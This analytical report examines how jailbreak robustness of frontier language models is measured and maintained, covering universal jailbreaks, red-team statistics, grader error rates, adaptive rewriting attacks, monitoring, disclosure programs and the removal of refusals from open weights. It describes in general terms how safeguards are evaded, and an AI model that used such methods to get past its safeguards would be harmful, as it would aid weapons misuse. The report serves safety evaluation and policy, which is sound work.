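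### Uncertain inputs

Specialists have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how long they will persist and how likely they are to succeed, with very few past cases to draw on. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how wide the range of such estimates can be. He models individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. He supposes that AI enables another 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan the attack. By his central estimate, the annual probability of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if nobody takes further precautions. But his 90 percent range for the higher figure is 0.15 to 13 percent, and the lower end equals his central estimate without the AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters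 (people with a strong record in forecasting) reviewed the work and gave a median of 0.6 percent, with a range from 0.1 to 3.3 percent.

A larger survey found a similar result for a slightly different event. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models gained certain capabilities. The agreement is encouraging, though people in the same field may share the same mistakes.

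There is some reason to doubt specialists' forecasts in particular. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the results of a randomized trial of AI help in laboratory work, and found that superforecasters were more accurate than biosecurity or virology experts. The forecasters also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift in laboratory skill, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. If these forecasts are right, a developer that assumed risk rises in proportion to laboratory uplift would overstate the risk.

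Clymer and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call their method a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that developers should treat a safety case with caution if its conclusion depends on the details. They argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none, since a developer that releases an AI model has made a judgment about the risk whether or not it writes down any numbers. Pessimistic inputs can guard against underestimates, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much pessimism would produce false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. The wide ranges are a more specific problem for a trigger, because if reasonable experts disagree by a factor of ten about the risk, they can also disagree about whether an AI model has crossed the threshold.

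### Attackers who are not novices

Evasion time depends on the attacker as well as the safeguards. Safeguards that take a novice 300 hours to evade might take a government's hacking unit 20. A state also has its own experts, so the model might save it little time on a known weapon, though it might save a great deal on a new kind. Each type of attacker would need its own buffer ratio.

The safety case of Clymer and colleagues covers only novices and one route to harm. The developer has to use capability tests to show separately that its model cannot add serious risk in other ways. Anthropic also distinguishes between threats. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. For new weapons with potential damage far beyond that of Covid-19, it recommends a higher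 standard, under which even well-funded and well-staffed groups would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. As of February 2026, Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to every use that might help such groups. It judged its models too weak to help them much, and worried that broader blocking would obstruct useful biology research.

Safeguards that would barely slow a state can still be worth having. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of open-weight releases, considers safeguards that sophisticated users can remove but that still deter some opportunistic users. In the model, these safeguards are worthwhile if the misuse they deter, together with any reduction in irreversible harm, outweighs the benefits lost and the friction for people using the AI for defense. Otherwise, they do more harm than good.

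### One jailbreak, many attackers

The formulas treat attempts as independent, but a universal jailbreak posted online helps every attacker at once. To address this, Clymer and colleagues simulate novices who start their attempts at random times, after which the safeguards fail completely. Attackers who are already partway through keep their progress and continue at the faster pace the unguarded model allows. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because attempts take so long, so the hypothetical developer's one-month response time would be fast enough.

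The three-month figure depends on the example's parameters and on the assumption that the published jailbreak does not attract more attackers. Clymer and colleagues concede that a month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open question.

Anthropic makes a similar argument for its real models. Its 2025 report on safeguards says that people seeking to build such weapons would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the company is most concerned about universal jailbreaks that don't make the answers worse. According to Anthropic, an earlier analysis had predicted that publicly known jailbreaks of this kind would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. As of February 2026, the company knew of no public universal jailbreak since it introduced upgraded classifiers in May 2025, although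 private testers had found some.

The number of days matters only if attackers have to keep coming back. Suppose a project needs fresh advice on 30 separate days, and a working jailbreak is available one day in ten. The attacker would need about 300 days. But someone who could ask every question in a single session would need a working jailbreak on only one day. Clymer and colleagues rule this out in their sixth assumption, and in their example experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. This is plausible for laboratory work, where the next question often depends on how the last experiment went wrong. But Anthropic says it has no confident view on whether a non-expert could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. If so, a universal jailbreak that works for an afternoon could be enough to cause most of the harm, and even a rapid repair would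 come too late.

### Monitoring and bans instead of robust models

A developer might be able to prevent catastrophic misuse even if skilled people can jailbreak its model. Building a biological weapon takes many requests, and the developer needs to catch only one of them. If monitoring has just a 4 percent chance of flagging each harmful request, the chance of at least one flag over 100 requests is 98 percent. People can then end the attempt by reviewing the flagged request, banning the user and informing the police.

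Access rules make this more practical. A developer could keep dangerous biology out of its main model and offer it through a separate service for users with verified identities. Banned users could not easily return under another name, and the police would know whom to look for. The service would also have much less traffic, so the developer could afford to have experts read the most suspicious exchanges. Tests of such a system would measure whether a red team could get, say, 50 varied requests answered without being caught, rather than how long it took to get the first answer.

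The hours an attacker needs to evade this kind of system understate what it can do. Clymer and colleagues count a ban as the time an attacker loses finding another account, but an arrest ends the attempt, and the risk of arrest may deter attackers from trying.

If an attacker needs only five answers, the same monitoring catches them just 18 percent of the time. If 200 people try and each needs 100 answers, about three of them get them all without being flagged. The calculation also assumes that each request gives the monitoring an independent chance to catch the attacker. Someone with a jailbreak that reliably deceives both the model and the monitoring would get all 100 answers unnoticed. The approach therefore still needs robust safeguards, but in the monitoring and identity checks instead of the model's refusals.

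Cybercrime is a harder case for access rules, because ordinary programmers and security staff need many of the same skills as attackers, and it is difficult to check every customer's identity. One argument for tolerating some misuse, as long as the total stays small, is that criminals already employ many capable hackers, so a model mainly saves them labor. That argument is less convincing for a model that can find flaws no other tool can. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, can justify a higher rating even if the jailbreak behind it is narrow or unreliable.

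The record of monitoring is mixed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, these included five cases of biological research that could have aided weapons development, and Anthropic responded by banning accounts and strengthening its safeguards. The cases show that monitoring can catch suspicious users, but there is no count of those it missed. Earlier in the year, Anthropic said it was giving less priority to offline monitoring, which looks for jailbreaks in past conversations, because the results had not been useful enough to act on.

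Stronger blocking has also become more realistic. Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent while adding 23.7 percent more computation. A developer that can do this has less reason to rely on catching attackers afterwards.

Both approaches depend on the safeguards covering everyone who can use the model. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its classifiers, including one large life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions. It lists the theft of such a customer's access key as a possible route for an attacker. Gaps can also be accidental or go unnoticed by outsiders. For eleven months, until April 2026, the company's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A red team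 that tested only the public service would have missed this gap.

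## How far the measurements can be trusted

Real tests give less certain results than the invented example, in which an attacker needed exactly 300 hours to evade a model's safeguards. Testers can try only a small sample of the possible attacks, and they usually rely on software to judge the model's answers. Developers also influence who tests a model, for how long, and how much outsiders learn. Most of these problems make a model look harder to jailbreak than it is, though a few make it look easier.

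### What finding nothing proves

FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks included no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that a share p of all the attacks in the tested space would be universal. The chance that 1,000 independent random attacks all fail is:

(1 − p)^1000

This chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent. A result of zero is even less likely if the true share is higher, so testers who get zero can rule out higher shares with 95 percent confidence. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Timm and colleagues use it in their cost estimates.

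The techniques in the test combine into more than 100 million attacks, and 0.3 percent of 100 million is 300,000. Because 0.3 percent is a maximum and not an estimate, the result is compatible with any number of working universal jailbreaks from zero to 300,000. A model with 100,000 of them (0.1 percent) would resist all 1,000 random attacks 37 percent of the time. To lower the maximum to 10,000, FAR.AI would have to run 30,000 random attacks without a success. The first stage alone would then take 1.2 million attempts per model, compared with 40,000 for the original 1,000 attacks.

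These figures are calculated as if the attacks were a random sample of the whole space. But FAR.AI spread them evenly over 23 basic strategies, so the figure of 300,000 holds only if each strategy has about the same number of variants. It tried only about 43 random attacks per strategy. Finding no successes in 43 tries rules out only success rates above roughly 7 percent, so one strategy could be a real weakness that the test missed. The calculation doesn't cover attacks built from other techniques.

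The minimum cost of $14,200 has the same basis. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95 percent confident an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. But the calculation sets a minimum for the average cost, and some attackers would spend less. If 0.3 percent of attacks worked, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within 100 tries, at less than a third of the average cost. The figure also depends more on the size of the test than on how well the models resist attack. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the random search also found nothing.

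The 500 expert-built attacks are further evidence that the two stronger models are robust. The expert did much better than the random search on the weaker models, so the expert would probably have been first to find similar weak points in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But one person chose these attacks by judgment, so nobody can calculate a confidence level from their failure.

### Errors by the graders

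A test can also miss a jailbreak that it has tried. FAR.AI's red team checked the three automated graders by reading 600 answers. The graders had missed 23.6 percent of the answers that people judged to be real jailbreaks, and had wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the failures. If these rates held for every attack, the share of successes on record would be:

recorded share = 0.764 × true share + 0.023 × (1 − true share)

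By this formula, an attack would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score the 75 percent that counts as universal. Even an attack that always worked would score only 76.4 percent on average. With 72 requests per domain and independent errors, it would score below 75 percent by chance about one time in three. An attack that worked on 90 percent of requests would reach 75 percent about one time in six.

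The error rates also differed between domains:

| Domain | Real jailbreaks missed | Failures wrongly flagged | True share needed to record 75% on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 11.4% | 0% | 85% |
| Chemical | 19.0% | 7.6% | 92% |
| Radiological/nuclear | 22.9% | 2.2% | 97% |
| Explosives | 26.9% | 1.2% | out of reach |
| Biological | 33.3% | 0% | out of reach |

In the last two domains, even a perfect attack would on average score below the threshold. This weakens the finding that no attack was universal in biology on any of the four main models. The test can still detect such attacks, since it found ten in the expert's set on an older model, Grok 4.3. FAR.AI also found universal jailbreaks for explosives on both of the weaker models. The graders' misses therefore probably cluster in certain kinds of answers, and the formula may underestimate how well the test detects the most blatant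 jailbreaks. The samples are also small. The biological miss rate comes from 60 real jailbreaks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 23 to 46 percent.

Timm and colleagues used the human review to measure the graders' errors, but did not use it to correct the number of universal jailbreaks. In a second round, reviewers reread the 84 answers on which people and graders had disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They reversed 18 of the human labels, which lowered the graders' miss rate from 28.5 to 23.6 percent. They did not reread the answers on which people and graders had agreed, so any shared mistakes remained, and the second round could only improve the graders' measured accuracy.

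The graders' miss rate for the full test could be much higher than 23.6 percent. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI chose 400 answers so that about half were ones the graders had flagged. Of the 206 unflagged answers, 58 (28 percent) were real jailbreaks. Flagged answers may have been much rarer in the full test. If the graders flagged only one answer in five there, and 28 percent of the rest were also jailbreaks, they would have missed more than half of all jailbreaks.

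The other 200 answers came from two well-defended models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. None of them counted as a jailbreak after the second round, so the graders had none to miss, and their miss rate for well-defended models is unknown. Timm and colleagues argue that grader errors do not affect comparisons between models. The evidence supports this for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, where the miss rates were similar, at 24.7 and 23.0 percent. There is no such evidence for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

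### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, which don't adapt to a model's answers, so its results are an upper estimate of robustness.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to child safety. An uncensored AI model acted as the attacker, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful.

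| Type of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises of the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting, guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Against Opus 4.8, repeated rewriting had 50 times the success rate of fixed disguises, but much of that gap comes from how Franco counted attempts. He tried six disguises on each request and counted each as a separate attempt, but he counted a whole series of rewrites as one. The disguises succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts. Even if each success was on a different request, the disguises worked on 1 percent of requests, compared with 8.5 percent for repeated rewriting.

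Adapting an attack to its target did not always make much difference. Against Fable 5.1, one persuasive rewrite worked almost as well as a guided series. In the earlier tests of small open models, ready-made templates even beat an adaptive search. Timm and colleagues offer the partial explanation that fixed attacks tend to stop improving against the most robust models. A fixed test is therefore most likely to overrate the models that score best on it.

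Franco's rates are for single harmful answers, so they do not show how many of the attacks were universal. The best evidence on universal jailbreaks is for GPT-5.6 Sol, where FAR.AI found none. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. They also appeared to leave the model as capable as before.

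AISI's and FAR.AI's results are compatible. AISI could see the reasoning of the program that screens answers, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the classifiers' immediate verdicts, none of which a real attacker has. OpenAI had also worked to fix the reported jailbreaks by the time it launched the model, a few days before FAR.AI ran its tests in the week of July 13. FAR.AI tested only chat conversations, whereas some of AISI's jailbreaks were for long tasks in which the model uses tools. Still, AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, and FAR.AI's result does not disprove this.

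OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks itself, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. With the best jailbreak it found, the model at first completed 10 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of cyber skills, despite the safeguards. After repairs, the model completed none of the tasks with that jailbreak.

GPT-5.5 had a similar history. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the fix. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for this model either.

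A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist over time as developers learn to block it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, AISI researcher Xander Davies says attacks become more sophisticated as defenses improve. A model's score on an old set of attacks could therefore rise even if the model is no harder for a current attacker to break.

### Comparing success rates across studies

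Success rates from different studies are comparable only if the requests, the graders and the number of tries are similar. Franco's results show how much the requests and graders can matter.

The five judges all assessed the same 6,840 attempts, which an initial scorer had already flagged as successes. The strictest judge called 20 percent of them harmful and the most lenient 66.5 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the success rate is 10.4 percent if one judge's vote is enough, 5.8 percent if four must agree and 1.4 percent if all five must. Opus 4.8 looks weakest if one or two votes are enough, but Fable 5.1 does if three or more are required. Fable 5 looks strongest under every rule.

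Which requests a study uses can also reverse its ranking of models. On phishing and ransomware, Franco's attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 26.7 percent of attempts and never against the newer Fable 5.1. On psychological manipulation, they succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 45.6 percent of attempts, the highest rate of the three models and much higher than the rate for Opus 4.8.

Researchers also have to decide how to count requests that get no answer. Fable 5 answered only 56 percent of Franco's attempts, compared with 91 percent for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got an answer, repeated rewriting succeeded at nearly the same rate against both models, 9.7 and 10.1 percent. He concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage against this attack comes from declining to respond. Similarly, when Timm and colleagues sent Fable 5 their 360 requests without any jailbreak, Anthropic's system blocked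 every one before the model generated an answer. A blocked request is a failure for an attacker whatever the reason, so the success rate across all attempts is the better measure of a buffer. But a developer that relaxed its blocking to accommodate legitimate users could quickly lose the advantage that blocking provides.

OpenAI also warns that scores from different tables of its prohibited-content benchmarks are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and data change. It calls the results of its jailbreak test "directional rather than definitive". Different tests of the same model can also give very different results. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests in one set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Someone who saw only the 59 percent figure, or only AISI's findings, could reasonably call GPT-5.6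 Sol weak, while FAR.AI's findings alone could lead them to call it very strong.

Rankings within a single test are more reliable. FAR.AI ranked the models in the same order under all its cost assumptions, and Fable 5 stayed ahead under all of Franco's voting rules. The safest way to detect a fall in robustness is therefore to repeat the same test with the same graders, though developers can prepare for a test that doesn't change.

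### Fitting the safeguards to the test

Developers have good reason to train on known jailbreaks, and OpenAI retests its models on those it has already found, as it should. But a developer can block a known attack without fixing the weakness behind it. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have patched the exact wording of published prompts but thought the underlying ideas would still work, so they adapted most of the prompts instead of copying them.

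FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted version of its report before publication, and suggests using its method to generate data for building safeguards. This should make models safer, but a perfect score will be weaker evidence in the next edition than in the first, because the developers may have trained on the same 67 techniques. FAR.AI could check for this by keeping some techniques secret. If a model resisted the published techniques but not the secret ones, its developer would have fitted the safeguards to the test.

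Improvements may also be narrow. With repeated rewriting, Franco's success rate on child safety fell from 10.2 percent against Fable 5 to 5.5 percent against Fable 5.1. With a single persuasive rewrite, his overall rate rose from 0.4 to 7.6 percent. Franco sees this as a sign that targeted repairs work but don't guarantee robustness elsewhere. His use of a different attacker model for Fable 5.1 may explain part of the change. A regulator that tested only for child safety would still have recorded an improvement.

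### Who does the testing

Developers choose most of the outsiders who test their models before release. Four private organizations spent more than a month looking for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. OpenAI has worked with its outside red teams over many launches, and argues that this builds up their knowledge of its safeguards. But a firm that hopes to be invited back has a reason not to embarrass its client. There is no sign that this affected the GPT-5.6 tests, and OpenAI itself published AISI's unfavorable findings.

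Developers also decide how much access testers get. For an earlier test of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards and versions of its models without certain guardrails, and switched off some protections so that AISI could examine the others separately. This access helps testers find weaknesses faster, so an hour of their work corresponds to more than an hour for an attacker without it, and their results understate robustness. A tester with less access might take longer to break the same model, so anyone reporting a measurement in hours also has to specify the tester's access.

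Short testing periods also limit what the measurements can show. Outside evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before release and now sometimes get only five days, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Five testers working eight hours a day could put in 1,000 hours in five weeks, but only 200 in five working days. In the invented example, the stronger model needed safeguards that would take 900 hours to evade. A five-day test could not confirm this, even if it is fair to add up the hours of different testers. If the testers found no way around the safeguards, they could report only that evading them takes more than 200 hours, and the developer would have to decide whether to release the model on that basis.

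### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

People who find jailbreaks after release often have trouble reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a specific way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run reward programs for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into these programs and sign nondisclosure agreements with no clear exception for warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

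Developers also judge the severity of reported jailbreaks, often by criteria they do not publish. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. In his experience, the developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix the problems. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has an incentive to classify a universal jailbreak as a less serious kind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that liability law may discourage developers from acknowledging reports at all, since a written record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them.

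Barton-Cooper and Gleave work in the field they want to reform, and they would benefit from better terms for testers. Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer can fix it would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but want researchers to be able to describe their findings in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set time has passed. They cite Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 as a better approach. It lets anyone submit a report without a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers about it.

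Obstacles to reporting jailbreaks affect any measure based on the number of known jailbreaks. Anthropic's statement that it knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025 is more informative because the company has a program for receiving reports. The same statement would mean very little from a developer that ignored reports. A developer could also improve its apparent record by making jailbreaks harder to report.

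Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organization that would receive reports, grade them by a published standard, alert every affected developer, and later publish statistics on how long the fixes took. They compare it to the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to that center. The project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

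### The UK AI Security Institute's principles

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* addresses several of these problems with a five-step process for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop and what assumptions this involves.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers off the system and those that keep the protection effective over time.
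3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work, and have third parties gather it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since people will find new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the justification.

The first step would make studies easier to compare. A claim that safeguards stop a novice with $30,000 needs a different test from a claim that they stop a government, and readers could see whether the developer had run the right one. The third step makes it harder to rely on a single favorable result, because it includes both red-teaming and tests on fixed sets of requests. A developer that followed it for GPT-5.6 Sol would have to consider FAR.AI's result and AISI's together. The fourth step helps with outdated tests, as long as the reassessment uses new attacks.

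UK AISI also recommends sharing the justification with outside reviewers and publishing a version of it, redacted if necessary. It accepts that developers may have to withhold some details for commercial reasons, so reviewers might not be able to check every claim.

The principles are recommendations, and a developer can ignore them or choose reviewers it expects to be sympathetic. They also don't specify a minimum number of hours or a maximum success rate, and the AI Security Institute presents its later example safety case as only one way to fill that gap. Better procedures can't remove the statistical limits, since 1,000 failed attacks are equally strong evidence whoever runs them. In the fifth step, the developer still judges whether its own evidence is good enough.

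## How safeguards weaken and recover, compared with bank capital

Even an accurate measurement of robustness can go out of date quickly. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3, then SpaceXAI's newest public model, in the week of June 29, 2026, and had to test Grok 4.5 two weeks later. A bank's capital also changes between reports, through profits, losses, dividends and new shares, but the bank can see these changes in its own accounts. A model's robustness can fall even when its developer does nothing, and sometimes the developer doesn't know it has fallen.

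### How robustness falls

A new universal jailbreak weakens a model's safeguards only against the person who found it, until that person sells, shares or publishes the method. Timm and colleagues note that people share and improve jailbreaks on social media, forums and chat servers. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find the building blocks of some working attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching on Google.

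Better tools have a similar effect. FAR.AI's cost estimates assume that the attacker already has its toolkit, so publishing a similar one would lower other attackers' costs toward those estimates. Cheaper access to a model also makes it cheaper to jailbreak, because the estimated cost is proportional to the price of each attempt. If SpaceXAI halved what it charges for Grok 4.5, the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak would drop from $58 to $29, with no change in the safeguards.

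Jailbreaks often used to make a model's answers worse, which gave some protection. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the tax disappears as models become more capable. An attacker who uses an old method on a new model may therefore get better answers than before, even if the method works no more often.

Developers can also weaken their own safeguards. They may relax filters that block too many legitimate users, leave some traffic unfiltered by mistake, or release a new version that resists attacks less well than the old one.

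### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on two successive versions of Grok. Ten of the 500 expert-built attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. The random search also found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 overall. SpaceXAI could truthfully have reported that its new model was much safer in biology, even though it was easier to jailbreak overall.

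The tests limited Grok 4.3's answers to 8,192 tokens and Grok 4.5's to 30,000, which gave Grok 4.5 more room for harmful detail. This probably made little difference, since the shorter limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1 percent of answers. The improvement in biology, from ten successful attacks to zero, is harder to interpret. The graders missed about a third of the real biology jailbreaks, but they used the same standard for both models, so their errors are unlikely to explain the fall. However, the ten attacks may have been variations on one idea, in which case SpaceXAI could have stopped them all by fixing a single weakness.

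This is one comparison of two models from one developer, so it can't show how often new versions are weaker. FAR.AI also tested the predecessors of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found no universal jailbreaks on the old or new models, so the test could not detect a change. The Grok result is still a good reason to test every domain again at each release. If the new version is more capable, its buffer ratio can fall even in a domain where the number of jailbreaks stays the same.

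### Open and stolen weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its trained refusals are the only safeguard left, and users can remove them by training the model further or editing the weights directly. *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, a short position paper, argues that developers can make removal harder by using training methods that keep a model refusing after someone has tried to retrain it, or that spread the refusal mechanism across more of the weights. But the paper was written in a single day, and it calls for thorough red-teaming to confirm the findings it cites. Even if these methods work, one person who succeeds in removing the refusals can share the altered model with everyone else.

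FAR.AI used a model of this kind, a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to help build its test. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights. The researchers used the jailbroken copy to write many of the harmful requests, and used its answers to work out what a harmful response to each of the 360 requests would contain. They did not check whether the answers were accurate, but anyone who can run the model can get detailed answers to the same requests that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused.

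Someone who steals a model's weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads published weights, but outsiders may not find out about the theft. A red team that tested the developer's public service afterward would get the same result as before, because the safeguards there would still be working. The developer can't repair stolen or downloaded copies. Tests of the public service don't measure the robustness of these copies, so a regulator would need separate evidence about how well a developer protects its weights.

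### Repair

A developer can usually strengthen a model's safeguards again if the model still runs only on the developer's servers. The developer first has to learn about the jailbreak through its own monitoring, a red team or an outside report, and then reproduce it. It can then block the exact prompt, train a classifier on examples of the attack, as Anthropic did after the June 2026 report about Claude Fable 5, or retrain the model to refuse. Updating a classifier does not require retraining the main model. Bounties can help the developer learn about a jailbreak sooner by giving people who find one a reason to report it.

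Blocking the exact prompt is the least durable repair, because the idea behind the attack can still work in new wording. OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6 Sol defeated the best jailbreak the company had found, but this does not show that variants would fail too. A better check would be to let the red team adapt the old attack after the repair and measure how long it takes to succeed again.

The speed and durability of repairs both affect how often attackers have a working jailbreak. If public universal jailbreaks appear one at a time, the share of days on which one is available is roughly:

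exposed share = repair time ÷ (repair time + time until the next jailbreak)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer takes 10 days to repair each jailbreak and the next one appears 90 days after the repair. A working jailbreak is then available 10 percent of the time. If the developer blocks only the exact wording, and someone publishes a variant after 10 days instead of 90, the share rises to 50 percent. Repairing each variant in 2 days would lower it to 17 percent, which is still higher than the 10 percent achieved with slower but more durable repairs.

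Too few repair times have been published to put real figures into this formula. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose statistics on fixes that would supply one of the missing numbers.

Building strong safeguards from a weak starting point takes much longer than repairing a single jailbreak. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results in their test to more than a year of work on layering safeguards. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced its own layered safeguards with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Other developers may be able to catch up faster, since FAR.AI says every weakness it found has known defenses that competitors already use.

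A later measurement can also show that robustness has recovered even though an attacker still has the instructions copied before the fix.

### Where the comparison with capital fails

Bank capital covers losses after they occur, whereas safeguards only reduce the chance of harm. If an attack succeeds, the safeguards provide nothing to compensate its victims, however many earlier attacks they stopped.

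On the other hand, failed attacks don't use up robustness the way losses use up capital. A model is as hard to break after 1,000 failed jailbreaks as it was before, and the developer may have learned from them how to make it harder. But one successful attack can remove most of the protection at once. Capital usually drains more gradually, as one borrower after another defaults, so a regulator has a better chance of seeing it fall through several thresholds.

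A bank can also use its capital to cover a loss on any asset, but robustness in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. Grok 4.5's resistance to the biological attacks gave no protection against the cyber attacks, which worked far more often. A developer therefore needs a separate buffer for each domain. However, many of the expert-built attacks worked in three or more domains, so a single new jailbreak could wipe out several buffers.

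An attacker can also choose among models. If several of them are capable enough for the job, the cost that matters is the lowest one:

market buffer = smallest cost of a jailbreak among sufficiently capable models

By FAR.AI's averages, that would be $58 for someone who could use any of the four models and had no preference between domains. Doubling the robustness of Claude Fable 5 would leave the figure unchanged. FAR.AI notes that attackers who move from model to model may give up or get caught before they find a weak one. The best-defended model's robustness also matters more if no other model can do what the attacker needs. Restricting one model can therefore reduce misuse if that model has a rare capability, but otherwise may only move attackers to other models.

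Customers of a sound bank have less reason to worry about a competitor's low capital, but it can still harm them. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve concluded that runs would probably spread to other banks unless the government guaranteed all deposits at the two. Weakness spreads between banks through frightened depositors, and between AI models because attackers can reuse techniques from one model on another.

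Robustness is easier to restore than bank capital in one respect, because a developer can repair its safeguards without raising money from outside the company. An undercapitalized bank has to find investors, who may stay away because they would lose their money if regulators closed it.

### Capital ratios as predictors of failure

Despite their faults, simple capital ratios do help to predict which banks will fail. Estrella, Park and Peristiani (2000), in *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure*, compared the ratios of US commercial banks with what happened to the banks between 1989 and 1993. Each bank counted once for every year it was in the data. The failure rate fell steeply as the leverage ratio rose:

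| Leverage ratio at the end of a year | Failed in the next year | Survived the next year but failed in the one after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or less | 81.9% | 61.5% |
| 0–1% | 61.7% | 59.6% |
| 1–2% | 48.6% | 54.4% |
| 2–3% | 28.1% | 29.1% |
| 3–4% | 10.9% | 20.9% |
| 4–5% | 4.7% | 13.9% |
| 5–6% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| 6–7% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of the banks that survived the first year.

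A regulator that acted on every bank with a leverage ratio below 5 percent, the current minimum for a well-capitalized bank, would have caught 91 percent of the next year's failures. It would also have acted on 3.2 percent of the survivors. Because so many banks survived, that amounts to about 1,400 false alarms, compared with 573 failures caught. A cutoff of 2 percent would have caught only 67 percent of the failures but affected 0.5 percent of the survivors.

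The capital ratio was a weaker warning further ahead, and the 5 percent cutoff missed 42 percent of the failures that came in the second year. Some of the first-year failures were also easy to predict, because 231 of the 628 banks that failed within a year had no capital left when the year began. For those banks, the ratio mostly showed that they were already insolvent.

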